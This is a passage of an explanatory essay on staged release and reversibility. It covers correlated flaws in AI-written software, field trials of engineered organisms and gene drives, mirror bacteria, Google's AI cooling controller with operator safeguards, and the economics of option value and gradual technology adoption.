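The outcome is far worse if the flaw is latent. Suppose each product gets a new version every 30 days, and each version spends one day in a canary. If the releases are spread evenly over the month, about 4,830 of the 5,000 products are in full release on any given day. If they all contain a flaw that a particular date triggers, it would affect about 97% of all users at once. Unlike the computers in the CrowdStrike outage, which all ran the same sensor, the affected programs could look completely different.

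The usual alternatives may also fail. Customers who switch to a competitor's product may encounter the same flaw. A team that rolls back may restore a version that an earlier model wrote with the same mistake. In the example with 1% hard inputs, a separately written old version would fail on half the inputs that make the new one fail. Successive versions of one product usually share much of their code, so the real overlap could be larger. Rollback works well for flaws that the latest release introduced, but poorly for mistakes that AI systems make every time.

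One advantage of a shared flaw is that many teams can help find it. A single canary that handles 10,000 requests will almost certainly miss a flaw that makes 1 request in a million fail, but 5,000 canaries of that size would produce about 50 failures in total. Somebody has to collect the failure reports and recognize that they have the same cause, since most teams would see no failure and the rest would probably see only one.

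### Evidence for the remedies

Using different models only modestly reduces shared failures. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 65% of pairs of flawed programs from the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools. Changing the programming language had a similarly small effect. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, but only by 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Models from different companies can also share nearly all their wrong answers. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. A team that wants models that fail differently should therefore measure how often they fail together on its own tasks.

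The evidence is better for invented packages. Churilov notes that in the original study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model, so asking a second model would expose many of them. That would not expose the 104 names that all five newer models invented. A list of approved packages protects against those too, as long as people check each package before adding it.

Voting removes errors that only one version makes, but a majority can overrule the best version. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares a vote among 15 models with the best single model. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A system that can stop safely can instead compare two versions and stop when they disagree, which is more cautious than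 voting but doesn't help when both make the same error.

There is almost no evidence on whether using different specifications reduces shared mistakes. In an early UCLA experiment, programmers wrote 18 programs from three specifications, but nobody tested the programs for independence. One person had written all three specifications, so Knight and Leveson considered them different only in form. Shape of Code reports that there is no known published study of how much a common specification contributes to shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous passage about angles, and a second specification might have exposed the ambiguity. But the specification clearly asked for the smallest circle, and rewording it would not necessarily stop a model from taking the same shortcut.

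A more promising approach is to require different methods of solving the problem. If programs come from two different processes, A and B, the chance that both fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance, Cov, measures whether the same inputs are hard for both processes. It can be zero or even negative. If A fails only on one set of inputs and B only on another, the programs never fail together. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, shows that different methods of development can reduce joint failures in this way. For the circle problem, a team could ask one agent for a geometric formula and another for a program that searches for the smallest circle step by step. The benefit depends on the methods having different hard inputs, and the small effect of changing tools and languages suggests that superficial differences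 are not enough.

Teams can also remove shared flaws by sharing tests. One test with three points almost on a line would have exposed the circle mistake in every program that contained it. A team that finds such a mistake can publish the input that triggers it, so that other teams can check their own programs without reading the code. This works only for flaws that somebody has already found.

No comparable experiment has tested staggered adoption, in which organizations switch to a new AI model or its code at different times, so the case for it depends on arithmetic. Suppose ten groups of equal size switch one month apart. If a flaw is discovered two weeks after the first group switches, only 10% of users have been exposed. If it is discovered after five and a half months, 60% have. If the flaw is triggered by a date after all ten groups have switched, it affects everyone, as it would without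 staggering. The last group also waits nine months for improvements, including any security fixes in the new version.

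## Field release of engineered organisms

A company can withdraw flawed software by persuading its customers to stop using it, but an engineered organism may reproduce and keep spreading after people stop using it. Since the 1970s, biologists and regulators have therefore moved such organisms out of the laboratory in stages, from contained trials to small field trials to general use. Their rules are among the oldest laws on staged release. These rules suit organisms that die out on their own, but a small trial protects much less when a few survivors can establish a population.

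### From Asilomar to the first field trial

In 1974, soon after researchers had learned to join DNA from different species, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment included sealed cabinets and filtered air. For biological containment, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Unlike a software sandbox, which restricts a program from outside, this weakness is built into the bacterium, and evolution can remove it.

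The participants also held that a few experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on the meeting. These guidelines at first prohibited releasing engineered organisms into the environment.

The first authorized release of engineered bacteria took place on 24 April 1987. Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein that helps ice crystals form, so plants suffer frost damage at temperatures they could otherwise survive. Steven Lindow and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for this protein. They hoped that these "ice-minus" bacteria would occupy the leaves first and keep the ordinary ones out. Regulators approved a field trial in 1983, but a lawsuit and further reviews delayed it. Before the authorized release, Advanced Genetic Sciences, the company developing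 the bacteria, injected them into trees on its roof without permission, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined it.

Workers in protective suits finally sprayed the bacteria on a small strawberry field in Brentwood, California. Opponents had pulled up many of the plants the night before. Lindow's group treated potatoes at another site a few days later. Researchers found less frost damage on the treated plants and few of the bacteria beyond the plots, but the company never sold the engineered strain.

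Supporters had a good argument for the trial, because bacteria without the gene already existed in nature. Some critics worried instead about widespread use, which might have effects that a trial in a strawberry field could not test for. Ice-forming bacteria also drift into clouds, where they may help start rain, so replacing them across whole farming regions might affect the weather.

### What each step must show in EU law

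In 1990 the European Union adopted two directives, one on the contained use of engineered microorganisms and one on deliberate release, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide*. *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) replaced the directive on deliberate release and set out a "step by step" principle. Developers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only gradually, and only if evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one is safe.

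| Step | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| Before a field trial | A description of the organism, the site and how they may affect each other; a risk assessment; plans for monitoring, waste and emergencies |
| After the trial | A report on any risks to health or the environment, with particular attention to products planned for later |
| Before general sale | Trial results, including tests in ecosystems that the product could affect; a new risk assessment; conditions of use; a monitoring plan |
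| Within ten years of approval | An application to renew the consent |

The authority normally has 90 days to answer a request for a field trial, and the developer may not start without its written consent. If new information about the risks appears, the authority can suspend or end the trial. A canary release at Google has a similar structure, but Google's system continues the release unless it detects that something is worse, whereas the developer in a field trial has to make a case for continuing.

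The rules are weaker on rollback. The directive's preamble says that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects may be irreversible. It says only that "means should be sought" for retrieving an organism after a severe problem.

Developers isolate a field trial to keep the organism from spreading, so the trial reveals little about how the organism would spread without isolation. If they relax the isolation to find out, the trial itself may release the organism.

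### Creeping bentgrass in Oregon

In the 1990s, Scotts and Monsanto began developing a creeping bentgrass for golf courses in the United States that survives the herbicide glyphosate, sold as Roundup. Groundskeepers would be able to spray a whole green and kill only the weeds. According to High Country News, Scotts ran dozens of field trials to show that the grass was safe and differed from ordinary bentgrass only in this resistance.

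*Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* (Zapiola and Mallory-Smith, 2017) describes the next, much larger step, in which farmers planted 162 hectares of seed fields near Madras, Oregon, in 2002. The fields lay inside a 4,500-hectare control area with rules on isolation distances. The state had chosen this dry region to keep the grass away from Oregon's main grass-seed industry, across the mountains. In August 2003, two windstorms blew seeds from the cut grass far beyond the control area. The growers removed the crop after that summer's harvest, but the fields had already produced both pollen and seed.

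EPA researchers measured how far the pollen had traveled. They placed ordinary bentgrass at known locations as sentinel plants to catch pollen, and also used wild plants already growing there. They grew seeds from both and sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate to see which survived. *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass* (Watrud, Lee and colleagues, 2004) reports that 75 of 138 sentinel plants and 29 of 69 wild ones had resistant offspring. Most of these plants were within 2 km of the fields, but the farthest sentinel was 21 km away and the farthest wild plant 14 km. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that 21 km was believed to be a record for pollen from any engineered plant.

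The distance is plausible because about 1% of the pollen is still viable after two hours, and a wind of just over 10 km/h carries it 21 km in that time. Monitoring at such distances is expensive, because a circle with a radius of 21 km has 110 times the area of one with a radius of 2 km. A trial that monitored only the nearby area would have found most of the affected plants but badly underestimated the spread.

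Even a wide survey can mislead if it measures only one way of spreading. In the 2006 survey, 62% of the established bentgrass plants tested were resistant. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith also grew seedlings from seeds collected from ordinary bentgrass in and around the control area. The resistant share of these seedlings fell from 2.7% in 2003 to 1.25%, then 0.25%, and finally zero in 2006, although the area sampled varied from year to year. These figures alone would suggest that the problem was disappearing. The escaped plants live for several years and spread by seed, and 90% to 99% of their seedlings inherited the resistance. Farmers and irrigation workers also kept spraying glyphosate along the ditches, which killed the ordinary plants competing with them.

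The gene also moved into other grasses. The researchers confirmed 82 resistant seedlings from redtop, a related species, and found one hybrid with a more distant relative. Hybrids may not look like bentgrass, so the people removing it can easily miss them.

Scotts tried to remove the escaped plants, and in 2007 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) fined it $500,000, the maximum. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith still found resistant plants every year from 2008 to 2016. In 2010 landowners discovered the grass in another part of Oregon, Malheur County, where it had arrived from seed fields across the river in Idaho. Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose* reports that Scotts found it at 400 places there in spring 2016, though some farmers disputed that number.

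Scotts gave up its plans to sell the grass, and the USDA stopped regulating it in January 2017. By law, the department could refuse a request to deregulate a plant only if it counted as a plant pest, and being a troublesome weed was not enough. High Country News reported that controlling the grass cost $250,000 a year and found nobody who believed it could be eradicated.

The damage has been modest. The grass clogs irrigation ditches, but it has no advantage over ordinary bentgrass where nobody sprays glyphosate. Carol Mallory-Smith, who says she warned regulators that the grass would escape, worries more about a weedy plant engineered to tolerate drought, salt or heat, because such a trait would help it in the wild. The many earlier trials had compared the plant with ordinary bentgrass, but they were too small to show how far its seeds and pollen would travel from a large field in a strong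 wind, which is what the escape depended on.

### The probability of establishment

Suppose that a team releases n organisms and that each has an independent chance q of founding a lasting population. By the same formula as for rare faults in a canary release, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If an established population does harm H, the expected harm is P × H. The number released affects P but not H, because a population with one founder can eventually grow as large as one with a thousand. In the table, q is 1 in 1,000 and H is $100 million.

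| Organisms released | Chance of establishment | Harm if established | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| 100 | 9.5% | $100 million | $9.5 million |
| 1,000 | 63% | $100 million | $63 million |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | $100 million | $100 million |

In the software example at the beginning, a 1% canary limited the damage from a flaw to $3,000 instead of $300,000. A small release of engineered organisms makes damage less likely but doesn't limit the damage if it happens. Many small releases together are also as risky as one large release. If ten teams each release 100 organisms, the chance that at least one population establishes itself is again 63%.

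A successful trial is also weak evidence of safety. If q is 1 in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 organisms has a 99% chance of ending without establishment. General use might then involve a million organisms, which would make establishment almost certain. The trial itself also has a 1% chance of causing establishment.

The formula overestimates the risk for organisms that need mates. A few plants or animals may fail to find any, so q is much lower in a small release than in a large one. The formula underestimates the risk if the organisms can evolve, since q may rise after the trial. H can also be smaller if somebody discovers the population early and removes it, which Scotts tried to do for years. To make a small trial safe, developers therefore need an organism whose descendants die out.

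### Self-limiting mosquitoes and gene drives

Oxitec, a British company, engineers mosquitoes of a species that spreads dengue fever. It releases only males, which do not bite. In its newer strain, the males pass on a gene that kills their daughters before they become adults. Their sons survive and pass the gene to only half of their own offspring, and the daughters that inherit it die. Without new releases, the gene becomes about half as common with each generation.

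Oxitec began a trial of engineered mosquitoes in the Florida Keys in 2021 under an experimental permit from the EPA. In 2022 it reported that the engineered gene had disappeared from the local mosquitoes within two or three months of the releases. This is the company's own result, but it is consistent with how genes are ordinarily inherited.

The limit applies only to the self-limiting gene, not to the rest of the organism's DNA. An earlier Oxitec strain was meant to leave almost no surviving offspring of either sex. *Transgenic Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Transfer Genes into a Natural Population* (Evans, Kotsakiozi and colleagues, 2019) found that other parts of its DNA had entered wild mosquitoes in Jacobina, Brazil, evidently through the few offspring that survived. The journal later published an expression of concern about how the paper had presented its findings, and nobody has shown that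 the mixing did any harm.

A gene drive has the opposite effect on inheritance. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring. In an animal that inherits a drive from one parent, the drive cuts the matching place on the other parent's chromosome, and the cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive. If this works with probability P (called the homing efficiency, and unrelated to the P above), the share of offspring that inherit the drive rises from 1/2 to (1 + P)/2. If carriers have f times as many offspring as other animals, a rare drive multiplies by f(1 + P) in each generation, and it spreads when

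f(1 + P) > 1

The table starts with 1,000 copies of a gene in a large, stable population. The drive in this example has a homing efficiency of 90% and reduces its carriers' offspring by 10%, so the number of copies multiplies by 1.71 each generation while the drive is rare.

| Generation | Self-limiting gene | Ordinary gene with no effect | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
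| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,710 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,000 | 14,600 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 214,000 |

If a trial of the self-limiting gene goes wrong, stopping the releases works as a rollback because the gene soon disappears, but stopping the releases of a gene drive changes almost nothing after the first few generations.

### How small a gene drive release would have to be

Some cuts heal without copying the drive and leave a changed site that the drive can no longer cut. Animals with this change are resistant to the drive, and some scientists suggested that resistance would keep an escaped drive from spreading. Noble, Adlam and colleagues tested this idea with a computer model in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (2018).

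Published experiments had reported homing efficiencies between 37% and 99%. By the condition above, a drive can spread even at 37%, as long as it reduces its carriers' offspring by less than 27%. This assumes an infinite population, but in a real one a few released animals may die before they reproduce. The model therefore follows individual animals, choosing at random which of them mate and which die.

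A typical simulation began with 15 carriers in a population of 500. The homing efficiency was 50%, and carrying the drive reduced fitness by 10%. Resistance eventually overcame the drive, but the drive first reached an average peak of about 35% of the population's gene copies. It also left resistant genes behind, so the population did not return to its earlier state. The average peak stayed below 10% only when more than half of the gene copies were resistant from the start.

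Releasing ten animals was nearly enough to guarantee that the drive would spread. If "nearly" means a 95% probability, the establishment formula gives each animal about a 26% chance of establishing the drive, and two animals together a 45% chance. Random variation matters more for mosquitoes because they have many young that die early or survive together. By the paper's scaling rule, about 33 malaria mosquitoes would be equivalent to the ten animals, which is still a tiny number for a field trial.

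Isolation helped only if it was almost perfect. The researchers divided the 500 animals into five groups and released the drive in one of them. When one animal moved between groups every two generations on average, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to reach another group. They warn that a drive tested on an apparently isolated island could therefore spread to other countries.

Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, raise the same risk for New Zealand, which wants to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. The possums are pests there but native wildlife in Australia, where they came from. A gene drive that eliminated them in New Zealand could do serious damage if one animal carrying it reached Australia.

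Noble and colleagues modeled gene drives that change a population rather than shrink it. They suspect that drives that shrink a population could also be invasive, but they had no model of their own to show it. But a drive that shrinks a population by making females infertile may eliminate the local animals before any of them carry it elsewhere. Nobody has tested either prediction in the wild.

Some newer gene drive designs would make a small trial informative again. *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) analyzes drives that spread only above a certain frequency. If the threshold is 30% and a team adds 100 carriers to 10,000 wild animals, the drive begins at about 1% and should disappear. If a few carriers wander into the next valley, they will be below the threshold there too. But to make the drive work at all, the team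 would have to release thousands of animals, and repeat this in every region.

### Phased trials and the end of the project in Burkina Faso

The US National Academies proposed a phased pathway for testing gene drives in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016). Research would move from preparation to laboratory work, field-based research, staged releases and then monitoring, with a decision before each phase. The Academies found too little evidence to support a release but considered highly controlled field trials potentially justified. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes a similar sequence in its *Guidance Framework for Testing Genetically Modified Mosquitoes* (2021), with trials in cages or at isolated sites between the laboratory and staged open releases.

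Noble and colleagues warn that even the contained field trials that the National Academies tentatively endorsed could spread a gene drive to other populations. If their model is right, the first field trial of a drive that spreads without a threshold may also be its general release. They conclude that such drives are best suited to purposes like preventing malaria, where the aim is to reach every population of the species. The drive's escape is then intended, but people still need to know beforehand that its effects are acceptable.

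Before any field trial of a gene drive, the research consortium Target Malaria tests it in small cages, then in large indoor cages that imitate natural conditions, and models its effect in the wild, as NewsGhana's *Inside the science* explains. One of the consortium's drives makes female mosquitoes infertile and controlled populations in large cages over a year. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that a newer drive, published in December 2025, also produces mostly male offspring and eliminated its caged populations without creating resistance. Cage trials are good evidence that a drive works on mosquitoes, but they cannot show what happens to other species when the mosquitoes disappear, or whether resistance that did not appear in cages would appear among billions of insects.

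In 2019 the consortium also released sterile male mosquitoes without a drive in Burkina Faso as a rehearsal. This was the first release of engineered mosquitoes in Africa. Such a trial can show whether staff can rear, transport and recapture the insects and whether villagers accept the work, but not how a drive would spread.

In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ended the Target Malaria project. It sealed the facilities that held engineered mosquitoes and ordered all samples destroyed, according to Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project*. Local groups had campaigned against the project, calling the technology unpredictable and objecting to the use of Africans as test subjects for foreign research. The military government had also been reducing foreign influence. Target Malaria replied that it had followed the country's laws since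 2012 and held all the necessary permits. There was no reported accident, so the decision to stop was political, and a staged process is supposed to allow such decisions.

Stopping was easy because no drive had left the laboratory. UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* reports that nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes and that Target Malaria hopes to start field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. The consortium is doing preparatory studies in Ghana. If Ghana ever approved a drive that spreads as it does in Noble and colleagues' model, a single government's permission would be a poor checkpoint, because mosquitoes could carry the drive across the border into Burkina Faso, whose government has rejected the research.

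Delay also does harm. The WHO estimated that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, or about 1,670 a day. Bed nets, drugs and vaccines can prevent many of these deaths without a gene drive, so the figure measures the size of the problem, not the number of lives a drive would save.

### Virus genomes designed by AI

The organisms described so far are existing species with a few changes. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors sometimes use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The researchers tested about 300 candidates, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these could infect bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus on which the designs were based.

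Roughly 19 out of 20 candidates failed, even though the models had proposed them and the researchers had selected them. Nobody could tell whether a genome would work by reading it, so the only way to find out was to run the experiment.

The researchers reported precautions that limited both what they could create and where it could go. The models' training data excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The researchers started from a bacteriophage that laboratories have used safely for decades, worked with harmless laboratory bacteria and kept everything contained. These precautions are sensible because they don't depend on predicting what each new genome will do. But once a model is public, its developers cannot stop somebody else from adding the missing data, so policy cannot rely on excluding data alone.

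European Union law defines an organism as anything that can replicate or transfer genetic material, which includes viruses. It allows a simpler procedure for releasing organisms that regulators have enough experience with in a given ecosystem. Regulators have no such experience with a virus whose genome an AI model has just written, and its similarity to a familiar virus is only partial evidence of how it will behave, because it was designed to behave differently. If AI systems produce hundreds of candidates at a time, assessing them case by case will also take far longer than designing them.

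### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists concluded that mirror bacteria should not get even a contained trial. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Nobody can make one yet, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that it is at least a decade away.

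The scientists worry that mirror bacteria would evade the defenses of existing life, which depend on the shape of molecules. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly through molecules that fit together, and reversed molecules often would not fit. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The scientists therefore cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They stress that the analysis is uncertain and that most of them were skeptical at first.

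The scientists also considered the usual precautions. Researchers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this. High-containment laboratories also have accidents. The scientists added that a safe strain would not stay safe, because somebody could remove its safeguards or use the published method to make a strain without them. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

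In the establishment formula, H may be so large that no value of n is small enough. Suppose an established population would kill a billion people, and a laboratory had a one-in-a-million chance each year of letting one become established. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. By the 3/p rule, it would take about three million years of accident-free work in such laboratories to be 95% sure that the annual risk was no higher than one in a million. The benefits appear limited, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

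The paper recommends against creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also recommends that funders refuse to support attempts and that governments consider controls on the main precursors. Some signatories gave up their own goals, including Kate Adamala, who had worked toward mirror cells and now opposes making them, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

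Some critics reply that the danger is too distant and speculative to justify restrictions now. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years for the technology. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, says it is probably some way off but could come sooner if only a few of the steps turn out to be hard. Adamala and colleagues see the lead time as an advantage because a rule is easier to agree on before anyone has invested heavily in the work it would prohibit.

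Another objection is that mirror bacteria might starve, because many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. The scientists accept that this would be a disadvantage, but answer that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough, even inside animals, for the bacteria to grow. This is a factual dispute about q, and evidence could raise or lower the estimate.

Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that restrictions should not stop useful work on such molecules while a living mirror cell is still a distant prospect. The warning exempts most of this research, so the disagreement is mainly about where to draw the line. Drawing it closer to a living cell would allow more research but leave less time to react. Supporters of the warning have since argued in *Think Global Health* that voluntary restraint is not enough and that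 governments need to make the limits last.

If nobody may build mirror bacteria, nobody can test them directly, and a mistaken warning about them might never be corrected. To test the warning without making the bacteria, Adamala and colleagues propose exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and measuring how strongly the cells respond. A strong response would weaken the case for a ban, and a weak one would strengthen it.

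## Google's cooling controller and the execution of opaque plans in steps

Operators can correct a bad setting in a cooling system within minutes, whereas nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that had spread. In 2018 Google reported that an AI system was adjusting the cooling in several of its data centers every five minutes. Operators could undo any adjustment, so they did not need to understand why the system had chosen it. Other plans are harder to divide into such steps. A company that rebuilds its factory may learn only years later whether the change was a good idea, and by then it may be unable to undo it.

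### From recommendations to direct control

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A large data center removes this heat with pumps, chillers that cool water, and towers that release it outdoors. These machines affect one another in complicated ways, and the best settings change with the weather.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a data centre's total energy use relative to that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended settings within safe limits (Evans and Gao, 2016, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*). Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. Evans and Gao report that the system cut cooling energy by up to 40% and overhead, which is all the energy not used by the computers,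 by 15%. On a typical test day, the overhead fell sharply when engineers switched the recommendations on and rose again when they switched them off.

Operators found carrying out the recommendations by hand laborious and asked whether the system could act by itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a version that can. Every five minutes it reads the sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards combinations whose predictions are low-confidence or that would break the operators' safety limits, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. A local control system in the data center checks this choice against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI system still breaks a limit, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state. Operators can also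 return to the old rules at any time.

Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its earlier level when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. These figures can't be compared with the 40% reported for the recommendations, which comes from a different measure. The 30% figure also compares the AI system with the past instead of with a control running at the same time, so other changes may have contributed. Google had set narrow limits, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

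### What has followed since 2018

The best public evidence comes from two later trials of a similar system, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). One was at a university and the other was in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI system and the ordinary rules controlled the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's settings would not affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had improved the ordinary rules beforehand.

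Engineers could explain some of what the system did. It sometimes made the cooling towers work harder to produce colder water, which reduced the chillers' energy use by more than it increased the towers'. Google's controller had surprised an operator by doing something similar in winter.

Outsiders know less about Google's own controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards for its actions. It excludes Google's data centers for lack of a public primary source showing that they used this method. Luo and colleagues, however, call the core algorithm in the trials similar to Google's. Google reports an overhead of 0.09 units of energy for each unit its computers use, compared with an industry average of 0.56, but building design and climate also affect that difference.

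Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says Google's 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. Newer systems differ in how much they control. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI systems for data centers, announced in March that its agent directly controls liquid cooling in working data centers and, by the company's own figures, reduces temperature overshoots by 75–80%. Salivio's *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (2026) reports that in October the data center company Aligned began deploying another Phaidra product, which can only read data and advise operators.

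### Why short steps suit an opaque controller

Water stores a lot of heat, so a bad setting may take a while to do harm. Suppose the cooling water is normally 3°C below its limit and the worst permitted setting warms it by 0.1°C a minute. The water then takes 30 minutes to reach the limit, and the controller can correct itself up to five times before that. If operators need ten minutes to notice the problem and ten more to restore the old rules, they can prevent damage without knowing what went wrong. But if the water warms by 0.3°C a minute, it reaches the limit in ten minutes, before they can restore the old rules.

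The length of a step therefore has to fit the speed of the system. Phaidra says chips training AI models can go from idle to full power within seconds, while ordinary controls take three to five minutes to respond. Its agent responds in under ten seconds. Nobody can approve decisions at that speed, so people have to set the limits in advance and let a machine enforce them.

Frequent decisions also produce evidence quickly. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If those decisions were independent, a year without a violation would show, by the 3/p rule, that fewer than about 1 in 35,000 breaks a limit. The evidence is weaker than that because one hot afternoon affects dozens of decisions in a row, but operators still learn far more than from a single decision about a factory.

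These safeguards require people to understand the cooling plant, even if they don't understand the controller. Luo and colleagues needed 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Building managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation but found it hard to list all such situations in advance. Some combinations of limits left the system with no permitted action. The limits on readings also depended on the AI system's predictions, so the system sometimes broke them, as the ordinary rule-based controller did.

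The researchers left one decision out of the trials, the order in which chillers switch on and off. That order can change only every few weeks, and the system has to share running time fairly among the chillers over that period. Three months would have given it only a handful of attempts to learn from.

### What the ability to stop is worth

Suppose an AI system proposes that a company rebuild its factory around an unfamiliar process. Nobody can tell from the plan whether it will work. The company estimates a 60% chance of gaining $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $200 million. It could spend $5 million on a pilot before deciding.

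| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 | −$20 million |
| Pilot that reveals the truth | 0.6 × 100 − 5 | $55 million |
| Pilot that misses half the bad cases | 0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 − 5 | $15 million |

The pilot is valuable only because the company can drop the plan after seeing the results. It doesn't make the process more likely to work, so if the company had to continue regardless of the results, the pilot would only add $5 million to the expected loss.

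Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and, independently, Claude Henry (1974) showed why this freedom matters. Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that its owner can preserve or develop. The owner can develop a preserved area later but cannot restore a developed one, so preserving it for now has an extra benefit if the owner may learn more in the meantime. Economists call this benefit option value, and it exists even for people who are indifferent to risk.

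Committing at once can be a mistake even if the plan looks profitable, because of option value. If the factory could lose only $100 million, committing would have an expected value of $20 million, but a pilot that revealed the truth would be worth $55 million. But if a competitor used the delay to reduce the possible gain from $100 million to $40 million, the pilot would be worth only $19 million, less than the $20 million from committing at once, so the company should not wait.

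Pilots can also wrongly reject good plans. If a pilot misses a share m of the bad cases and rejects a share a of the good ones, the original example has an expected value in millions of dollars of

V = 55 − 80m − 60a

If the pilot rejects no good plans, it is worthwhile only when it misses less than about 69% of the bad ones. If it rejects half of the good plans, that limit falls to about 31%.

### Gradual adoption when harm is partly irreversible

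Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply a similar idea to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may cause a disaster, and people learn about the risk over time. After a disaster, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, so the harm is partly irreversible. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

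A simplified example shows why. Suppose the technology has a 30% chance of being dangerous and, if it is dangerous, a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. A use that earns $1 million a year is worthwhile in any year when the expected harm is less than $1 million.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Chance of a disaster in the next year | Largest potential harm worth risking |
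|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6% | $17 million |
| 5 | 12% | 2.5% | $41 million |
| 10 | 4.4% | 0.9% | $114 million |

An office could start using the technology to sort its mail immediately, while a chemical plant that could cause $100 million of harm should wait about ten years. A single rule for all sectors would make the office wait too long or the plant start too early. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that uniform regulation helps but is generally not enough. Without regulation, companies may adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the harm.

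The model also implies that faster progress is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the potential harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

The example assumes that a dangerous technology has the same chance of causing a disaster each year. If the danger appears only when almost everybody uses the technology, ten years of limited use without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. Microsoft's gateway servers also ran for months without trouble before an unusual load exposed their defect.

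### When checkpoints fail

A checkpoint is useful only if a bad plan would look different from a good one by then. In the factory example, six months of production might show whether the new process makes acceptable parts, but not whether it corrodes the machines within five years. Before starting, the company should therefore work out what it would expect to see at the checkpoint if the plan were bad. If it would expect to see the same thing with a good plan, it needs a different test or a later checkpoint.

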